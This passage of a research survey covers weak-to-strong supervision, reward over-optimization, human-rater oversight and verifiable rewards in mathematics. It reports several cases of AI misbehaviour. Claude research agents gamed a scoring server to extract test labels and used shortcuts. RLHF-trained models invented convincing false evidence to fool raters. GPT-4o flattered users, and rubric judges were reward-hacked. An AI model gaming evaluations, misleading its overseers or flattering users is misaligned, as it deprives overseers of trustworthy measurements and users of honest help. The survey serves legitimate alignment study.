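The first two rows show accuracy, and the last shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers. Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improved PGR over the best alternative by a relative 55% on images, 57% on text and 33% on preferences. On images, PGR rose from 10% to 16%, which added less than two percentage points of accuracy and left the student 30 points below the ceiling. OpenAI's confidence loss helped even less, with a PGR of 3%.

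Copies of one model are also a poor stand-in for a group of human experts. When Jeon and colleagues trained each supervisor on data from different cameras, hospitals or periods, RAVEN still did best, but only narrowly, with 51.2% against 50.1% for the next best.

### Trusting some labels more than others

RAVEN gives a supervisor the same weight on every example, although the supervisor's reliability may vary widely from question to question. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, judge each label separately. Using questions with known answers, they train a small network to read the supervisor's internal activity as it finishes an answer and estimate the chance that the answer is correct. They then apply the network to a new dataset and train the student only on the labels the network rates most likely to be correct.

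On multiple-choice questions, a one-billion-parameter supervisor was right 43% of the time. A 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on a random selection of the supervisor's labels, and 80.9% after training on the labels that a trust network rated most trustworthy. Training on correct labels gave 81.2%. The trust network had been trained on a different set of multiple-choice questions, so its ratings were still useful after some change in subject matter.

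In chess, training with the method sometimes worked better than training on correct labels. A supervisor that solved 7% of puzzles trained a student that solved 44%, compared with 40% for a student trained on the same number of correctly labelled puzzles. About 5% of the trusted labels were wrong according to the dataset, but replacing them with the official answers changed the result very little. The advantage came mostly from the method's choice of puzzles. These tended to be easier, but a random selection of equally easy puzzles didn't help the larger students. With a different family of models, the largest student solved 42%, compared with 55% when it was trained on correct labels.

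In the maths experiment, a supervisor that solved 4% of competition problems helped raise a student from 18.9% to 26.6%, close to the 27.4% the student reached with correct labels. This is less impressive than it looks, because unfiltered labels from the same supervisor had already raised the student to 26.0%.

Trust functions also need some correct labels in the same format as the new task. For example, they became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved them from multiple-choice questions to chess. On a task beyond human ability, people would have to train the trust function on easier questions and hope that the internal signs of a correct answer stay the same on harder ones.

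### What the student inherits

Even a perfect estimate of each supervisor's accuracy would not settle which one to use. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show this for a student that is a linear model, and so can learn only certain patterns. Split the supervisor's error into a part the student can learn, a, and a part it cannot, b. In the simplest case, the average squared errors are

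supervisor's error = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖²

student's error = A + ‖a‖²

where A is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student inherits a and filters out b.

In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6. This could happen if A is 2 and the supervisor's error has two parts, one worth 4 and the other worth 1. The student's error is 3 if it inherits the small part and 6 if it inherits the large one. A less accurate supervisor can therefore be a better teacher than a more accurate one if its mistakes are harder to copy. Similarly, OpenAI's students quickly picked up errors that all fell on the longest questions.

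Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data isn't always enough to identify the better supervisor. They construct two situations with identical questions, supervisor answers and resulting students. The first supervisor's student outperforms that supervisor in one situation and does worse than it in the other. Only the correct answers differ, so no method that lacks correct labels can tell the two situations apart. RAVEN gets around this by assuming that the group is mostly right.

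A few correct labels can be enough to choose between supervisors. Roughly, the number needed grows with the number of supervisors being compared and doesn't depend on how complex the student is. The theorems cover linear students and squared errors, so they don't directly describe fine-tuning a whole language model. But they suggest that a good use of scarce expert time is to check a small sample carefully and decide from it whose other labels to use.

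### Throwing the human labels away

If people are bad enough at a task, their labels may do more harm than good. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a base model label the data itself. Their algorithm, called internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together, and scores each set D by

U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

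The first part is high when the model can easily predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea. The second part penalizes contradictions, such as calling A better than B and B better than A. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose four statements need labels: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. There are four ways to label them without contradiction. Labelling honesty and cheating as more harmless follows no common idea, so the model can't predict one label from another. Labelling lying and cheating as more harmless is consistent, but it conflicts with what the model learned about the word "harmless". Labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless gets the highest score.

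Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts by labeling about eight examples at random. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from poor initial labels.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. Five annotators averaged 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters reached 80% using labels from ICM, the same as with correct labels. It scored lower using the annotators' labels.

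### How a model can have a skill that no one has

The bloggers knew their own gender and didn't need to be good at guessing a stranger's, but guessing an author's gender helps a model predict the text. If a post's style makes a male author more likely, the phrase "my wife" becomes more probable later in the post, and when it appears, training strengthens the link between that style and male authors. Over millions of posts, the model can learn many weak clues that no reader has combined.

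The text, like Tycho Brahe's records of Mars, contains evidence of patterns that its writers didn't know about. The model's skill therefore comes from human text but not from human judgment, and ICM's labels only have to indicate which of its skills to use.

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues got about 75% on the blog task by simply asking the base model, compared with about 65% in the original study. They suspect that differences in the prompt explain part of the gap. The model therefore does seem able to beat the annotators, but ICM may have added only a few points to its accuracy.

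Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the blog task, its labels reached about 65% accuracy and then fell to 60%. A simpler method worked better. It removed contradictions from the model's answers in one round, then used those answers as examples in the next prompt. On three other datasets, this closed 83–100% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. Even examples with random labels closed at least half of that gap, apparently because they showed the model what kind of question it was answering.

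The three datasets covered school maths solutions, common misconceptions and the quality of chatbot answers. Wen and colleagues had reported that ICM roughly matched correct labels on the first two. On the misconceptions, though, ICM had information about which answers to a question shared the same correct label, so labelling one obvious answer could reveal the labels of the others. On chatbot answers, ICM beat training on individual people's ratings by 68.0% to 65.5%, but the test used the majority vote of four people as the correct answer. A model can score well on that test by predicting the typical rater's judgment, so the result is not evidence of judgment beyond human ability.

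These comparisons used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly another ten percentage points, while the simpler unsupervised methods that Shrivastava and colleagues tested mostly gained nothing or collapsed. They did not test ICM on the larger sets, but they think it might fall behind too. Unlike elicitation, a large set of correct labels can teach a model something new.

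### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also tested their method, ICM, on a preference they had invented. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. The model had to pick the better poem with no hint about the rule, and ICM did no better than guessing.

The model can recognize the word "sun", but it has no reason to use that as the standard for judging poems. Someone might equally prefer poems about the sea, or poems without the letter "k", and each of these rules would give a perfectly consistent set of labels. ICM picks the set that is most natural to the model, which presumably reflects what people usually mean by a good poem. Pretraining text contains evidence about who wrote a blog post but not about a preference the researchers had just made up, so a person has to supply that information, although a few labelled examples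 might be enough.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes the same point with a proof that methods like ICM succeed when the pretrained model's expectations are a good approximation of the process that produced the correct answers.

An arbitrary preference is an easy failure to foresee. A more worrying one is that the most natural set of labels may answer a different question from the one people asked. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked models whether political statements were factually correct. With nearly every method they tried, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On maths problems, most methods lost over ten percentage points when the prompt mentioned that some character agreed with one of the solutions. (They did not test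 ICM itself, but they did test the simpler method that had replaced it.)

They also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths, so their confidence could not be used to identify questions with no settled answer. The researchers could see the errors on the maths problems because they had an answer key, but Canavan and colleagues point out that such a failure could go unnoticed on a beyond-human task. If a widespread human misconception is more natural to the model than the truth, a method that rejects human labels could still reproduce human judgment.

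### Claude's search for better methods

Weak-to-strong training suits automated research because a computer can score any new method by its PGR. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better methods. Each had its own workspace and a different vague suggestion about where to start. They shared findings on a forum and sent their models' predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

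A language model with half a billion parameters supervised a student model with four billion in picking the better of two chatbot answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the accompanying technical post by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes several of the methods. One, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the labels that best match how the student groups examples. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong and combines that estimate with the student's prediction, so that unreliable labels have little influence. Both build on the familiar idea of letting the student's predictions override the supervisor's labels, but apply it more selectively.

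The 0.97 is probably too optimistic. Claude could submit predictions as often as it liked, so it was partly tuning its methods to the test questions. A better test applied the two best methods to tasks they had not been designed for. The researchers could adjust settings such as the learning rate but not the methods themselves.

| Task | Best method | Second-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Judging maths solutions | 0.94 | 0.75 |
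| Judging computer code | 0.47 | Below zero |

The score of 0.47 on code was still about double the best human-tuned result. The second method relied heavily on predictions the student made before training, which were much less accurate on code than on maths.

According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic then tried the method that estimates the supervisor's errors, applying it to Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system and data on helpful answers. The score improved by half a point, which was within the range of chance. They attribute this to the base model's opinions being too weak on the company's data to correct many labels. They had elicited those opinions in only one simple way, by having the model choose A or B without reasoning first, and they suspect that better elicitation would help.

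That is plausible, but one failed trial can't show whether the elicitation was poor or the method works only on small models. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets it worked with.

### High scores without a supervisor

Some of those features had nothing to do with weak supervision. On maths, Claude noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so the student could pick that answer without using its supervisor. On code, Claude ran the programs to see whether they worked. It also grouped programs by which model had written them and learned which groups contained more mistakes.

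Claude also found ways to exploit the scoring server. It could change its answer to a single test question and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. It also trained many versions of a model with different random settings, kept the one that happened to score highest, and used that to train the next generation. The researchers had not predicted any of this. They disqualified the entries they caught and used the chat task for the main search because it offered fewer shortcuts.

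Running a program is a better way to find out whether it works than asking a weak supervisor. But relying on that check defeats the purpose of the experiment, which was to prepare for tasks where no such check exists. Testing on less familiar questions didn't expose the shortcuts either, because the shortcuts worked there too. For example, the most common answer may still be correct in a harder set of maths problems.

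Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommended searching across several datasets at once, and later work supports this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each behaviour, a method had to improve results on three to five different tests, and Claude got no credit if any test did not improve. For all ten, the top method also did better than no training on a test Claude had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from a search that used only one test did not generalize. Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 research attempts.

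These searches were possible because someone already had the correct labels or a trusted test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much of the research needed to make advanced AI safe depends instead on judgments that people reliably get wrong and can't easily check. Anthropic hopes that a sufficiently general weak-to-strong method could train models to make such judgments. Bowkis and colleagues reply that researchers would have to predict how well the training carries over, because they couldn't measure it. Asking people whether the results look right is an unreliable substitute, because a model trained for human approval will tend to make the mistakes its reviewers are least likely to catch.

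## Models optimized to please human raters

Reinforcement learning on human ratings can take a model beyond the answers that people wrote. Training favors whatever the reward model scores highly, which can include answers unlike any that the raters compared. Because the reward model was trained on those comparisons, its scores for unfamiliar answers may not match what people want. When the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

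### A stand-in for the human rater

Measuring over-optimization with real people would take a huge number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated its scores as the true reward, used it to label the better answer in 90,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both reward models.

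One way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. A larger n moves the chosen answers further from the model's usual ones. Gao and colleagues measured this distance as d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new answers and the old. For best-of-n, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true reward R closely followed these curves:

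R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast over-optimization reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it still fit the results when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

For a worked example, take invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, and suppose that the measured reward simply equals d. (In the experiments it rose only roughly in line with d.)

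| Answers sampled (n) | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The true reward peaks at d = α/2β = 2, or about 148 answers. With these values, the best of 60,000 answers is barely better than the best of four, but a developer who saw only the measured reward would conclude that the extra search had been worthwhile.

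Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. An answer with measured reward m then has an expected true reward of

m × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

This is less than m but still rises whenever m rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may score longer answers higher at any length, and the search will then favour answers far longer than any in the comparisons.

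Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage. Penalizing the model for moving away from the original, a common safeguard, helped no more than stopping training earlier. *Direct* methods, which train on preferences without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same kind of curve to them.

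More ratings help surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, K is the limit on KL, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the ratings are the limiting factor, increasing the comparisons from 10,000 to 100 million raises the maximum by only about 40%. The predicted pattern very closely matched experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the human.

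In all these experiments, the stand-in for human raters is right by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that real raters may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, an error their setup does not include.

### Wrong answers that raters approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people as evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

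For reading, the researchers trained one version of the model using ratings of similar arguments and another using general preferences from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. They chose this reward because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

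| | Reading, ratings of arguments | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the first reading experiment, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. They had not reduced their effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, and on programming they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before.

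The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied more on tests, but the programs often passed every test a reviewer wrote. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models fooled raters far less often, so the problem was probably the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

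A human simulator, a model that gives the answers people would believe even when it has information that contradicts them, would produce this pattern. But the experiment doesn't show that these models had such information. They had only about seven billion parameters, and may simply have learned a persuasive style that they applied to right and wrong answers alike. The tasks were also within human ability, since people with unlimited time had supplied the correct answers to the reading questions and the full set of programming tests. The raters were limited by a shortage of time, which is also common in commercial rating work.

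### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

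The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither this account nor OpenAI's later one reports a test of the thumbs ratings alone, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

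OpenAI failed to catch the problem before release for much the same reason. Users in a trial seemed to like the new version, but the trial measured approval, as the thumbs ratings did, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

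Many of these users may have judged correctly that they enjoyed the answer. They were not missing an error in a long passage. But a developer can't learn from a thumbs-up whether the user will regret the advice next month, and the people who noticed the problem were using a broader standard than immediate approval.

### Scoring answers against a rubric

Many developers now replace overall ratings with rubrics, which are lists of specific things a good answer should contain or avoid. A second model, the judge, checks each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items satisfied. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but the judge can still be wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias, and noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias while true quality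 stays flat or falls.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge grading its answers, and had three leading models check the grading. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited rubric items that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. The weak judge typically gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied what the rubric asked for.

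A stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. On the medical questions, the three checkers preferred the model trained with the strong judge 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model 78.4% of the time when they did not. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

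The checkers were also AI models and may share blind spots with the judges, although they agreed with human experts on individual items about as well as experts agree with each other. A set of rubrics written by doctors also gave most of its weight to things an answer should include, so the imbalance isn't limited to automatically generated rubrics.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random rubric items at each training step so that the rubric keeps varying, and *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues decide when to stop training by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to its own rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in context. In their experiments, the gap between the two probabilities stopped shrinking at about the point where real improvement stopped, while the weak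 judge's score kept rising.

### Is judging easier than producing?

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) give the usual defence of human ratings, which is that people can typically evaluate an AI's output faster and more easily than they can demonstrate a good one. If so, raters could keep training models for some time after the models begin to outperform them.

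Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this by giving 32 graduates exam questions. On school mathematics, people who answered directly were right 66% of the time, compared with 83% for those who first read two other people's solutions and 91% for those who also read two critiques of the solutions. Part of this gain comes from pooling several people's work. A simple vote among five direct answers was right 82% of the time in mathematics and 84% on civil service questions, where people who had read solutions and critiques were right 86% of the time.

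The advantage was smaller when people judged a model stronger than themselves. On harder mathematics questions, people scored 44% alone and the model scored 63%. People reached 69% after reading two of the model's solutions and 70% after also reading two of its critiques, but a further round of critiques lowered their score to 66%. On an English test, people who read the model's solutions scored less than two points higher than the model.

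These people were judging answers that had not been optimized for their approval. In that situation, judging an answer may well be easier than producing one, but the reading and programming experiments suggest that judgment can still become unreliable once a model has been trained to win the judge's approval. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, strong models recovered little of their potential accuracy when they learned to predict human preferences from a weaker model's labels.

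### Critiques and other help for raters

Even without that pressure, experienced reviewers miss many errors. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to hide bugs in programs, then asked other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, to review them. The reviewers spent about 50 minutes on each program but caught far fewer bugs than CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write critiques. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training answers that raters had marked "flawless".

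CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. This was measurable because the contractors who compared the critiques knew which hidden bugs each one should have found.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual errors. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%, but people did better than the AI on the sentences it was least confident about. Giving those sentences to a group of people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see search results and quotations that the AI had selected, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

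When people also saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they were no more accurate overall than with no help. They were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. After more practice, people reached 82.7% accuracy unaided. The quotations no longer helped, and a display with the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Some of the earlier rise to 91.3% may have come from practice, since the comparison used unaided ratings from a previous round.

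People who know little about a subject may be right more often if they accept the model's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Talking to a language model raised their accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Seeing arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results. They concluded that people had probably helped because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

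A critic may not need to judge the final answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* by Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), a small model criticized a larger model's answers, and the larger model revised them. The larger model's score rose from 62% to 72% on a test of following instructions. A critic that solved 40% of the problems on a competition mathematics test helped raise the larger model's score from 72% to 75%, or two more problems out of 60.

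The chance to revise may explain much of the gain. Without critiques, at least one of the larger model's 16 attempts at an instruction succeeded 78% of the time. This rose to 88% when the model revised its answers using critiques, even though the researchers had chosen, where possible, critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On difficult science questions, though, such critiques were slightly worse than none. Jin and colleagues therefore trained the larger model only on critiques that had led to a correct revision, and they needed an answer key to find them.

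## Mathematics, where answers can be checked

In mathematics, developers can replace human raters with a checker. The simplest kind compares a model's final answer with a known correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning with such rewards was the main advance behind reasoning models like o1-preview. Because nobody rates the working, the model can use methods that no person would have approved or thought of. But training can strengthen only answers that the model already sometimes produces, and its first answers draw on what it learned in pretraining. The checker might therefore add a new ability, or it might only make one that came from human text more reliable.

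### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The score for a whole test is the average over its problems. Since p is unknown, researchers usually sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers drawn from the n include a correct one. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

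Suppose a base model solves each problem on a test in 1% of its attempts. After training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 92 | 60% | 60% |
| 256 | 92% | 60% |

Anyone who wants a single answer should use the trained model. But the base model can solve problems that the trained one has lost, and with 256 attempts it solves far more of them. (Those attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right.)

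Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on maths problems with known answers. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every maths test when both were given more attempts, typically tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on a test called Minerva, the largest base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points. In a training run the researchers did themselves, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

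Each base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. In a test of only two problems, Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled the base model's more typical answers. The trained models solved a narrower range of problems partly because their answers were less varied. Raising the temperature to restore variety helped a little, but the base models still solved a wider range.

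Distillation, in which a small model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, by contrast raised pass@k above the base model's at every k tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that training with a checker made the model's existing reasoning more frequent, while distillation taught the small model new reasoning.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k can also reward luck. Every answer on the AIME, an American school competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models often reach the right answer by faulty or incomplete reasoning. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. On this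 measure, with another language model judging the reasoning, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

They also explain how a checker that sees only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and s the share of attempts with sound reasoning. The training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, and strengthens the attempts that beat it. On average,

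sound reasoning exceeds the group average by (1 − s)(α − β)

unsound reasoning falls short of it by s(α − β)

If 20% of attempts are sound (s), and sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time (α) and unsound ones 10% (β), the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts earn 0.9 on average and unsound ones 0.1, so training favours the sound ones even though nobody reads them. This argument assumes that some attempts are already sound, so it explains how good reasoning becomes common but not where it comes from.

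Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school maths questions that the base model answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and for five of six such questions on the AIME. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests. Luck therefore can't explain the whole result, but the hand-checked samples were small, and the judge in the opposing study may have made mistakes. Wen, Liu and colleagues also point to another team's model that kept its lead over its base model on recent programming problems, so the effect evidently depends on the training and the task.

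### How the range can shrink and then grow

These findings are compatible if a single training run can narrow a model's range at first and widen it later. Yue and colleagues' runs sampled eight answers per problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of these groups of eight contain no correct answer, so training has no above-average attempt to reinforce. If it solves a problem half the time, almost every group contains both correct and incorrect answers to compare. Early training therefore mostly reinforces methods that already work often, which makes the model less likely to use rarer ones.

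Once the model gets the easier problems right every time, those groups no longer contain differences to learn from. Most of the remaining learning comes from rare successes on hard problems, so the range may start to grow, provided the rare methods have not disappeared by then. Wen, Liu and colleagues mention a similar suggestion by other researchers, that earlier experiments covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. When Yue and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem instead of eight, pass@k improved slightly, as this account predicts, but the base model still scored higher.

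A curriculum that moves from easier to harder problems could help with problems that a model almost never solves. If a solution has 40 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it would complete the solution about once in a trillion attempts, so the checker would almost never have a correct solution to reward. If practice on shorter problems raised the model's reliability to 95% per step, it would complete the whole solution 13% of the time. Its pass@1,024, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, would rise from almost zero to almost 100%, even though the base model could already do each step.

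Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on definition. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could likewise have played any of its later winning games by chance, but it would be odd to say that it already had the ability to play Go. A limit measured at k = 256 or 1,024 is a practical one, and training can move it by making long chains of steps reliable.

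A solution in the base model's range also doesn't have to be a copy of anyone's judgment, because the model may have combined familiar steps in a way that no person had. Pass@k can't test whether it did, because the problems came from people who already had the answers.

### Proofs that a computer can check

An open problem has no answer key, but a proof assistant can still check a proposed proof. In Lean, the one mathematicians use most with AI, the definitions, theorem and proof are all written as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier theorems. Persuasive writing, which helped models convince human raters, does not affect this check.

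People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about, since a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. The software can also be wrong. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that bugs in the kernel have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and warns that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. That would be reward hacking against a checker, which does not seem to have happened so far. According to Aaronson, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been retracted.

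On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000, a success rate of roughly 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Lean certificates covered 42%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. A 9% success rate would be of little use if nobody could tell the successes from the failures, and a certificate lets people do this without understanding the proof.

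One result was a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, getting even slightly closer to the best solution than a standard method does is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent many years working towards a proof. The new proof cited a lot of earlier work, often confusingly, but its central construction was a completely new code with its own test, which Moshkovitz called "some alien craziness". She still thought that a proof might exist using a more natural code. People supplied the conjecture and the cited work, but an expert on the problem would not have chosen this construction.

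### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted a standard assumption in computer science. The problem 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables, such as "A or B or not C". Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Under this hypothesis, better algorithms could reduce the exponent, but not below cn.

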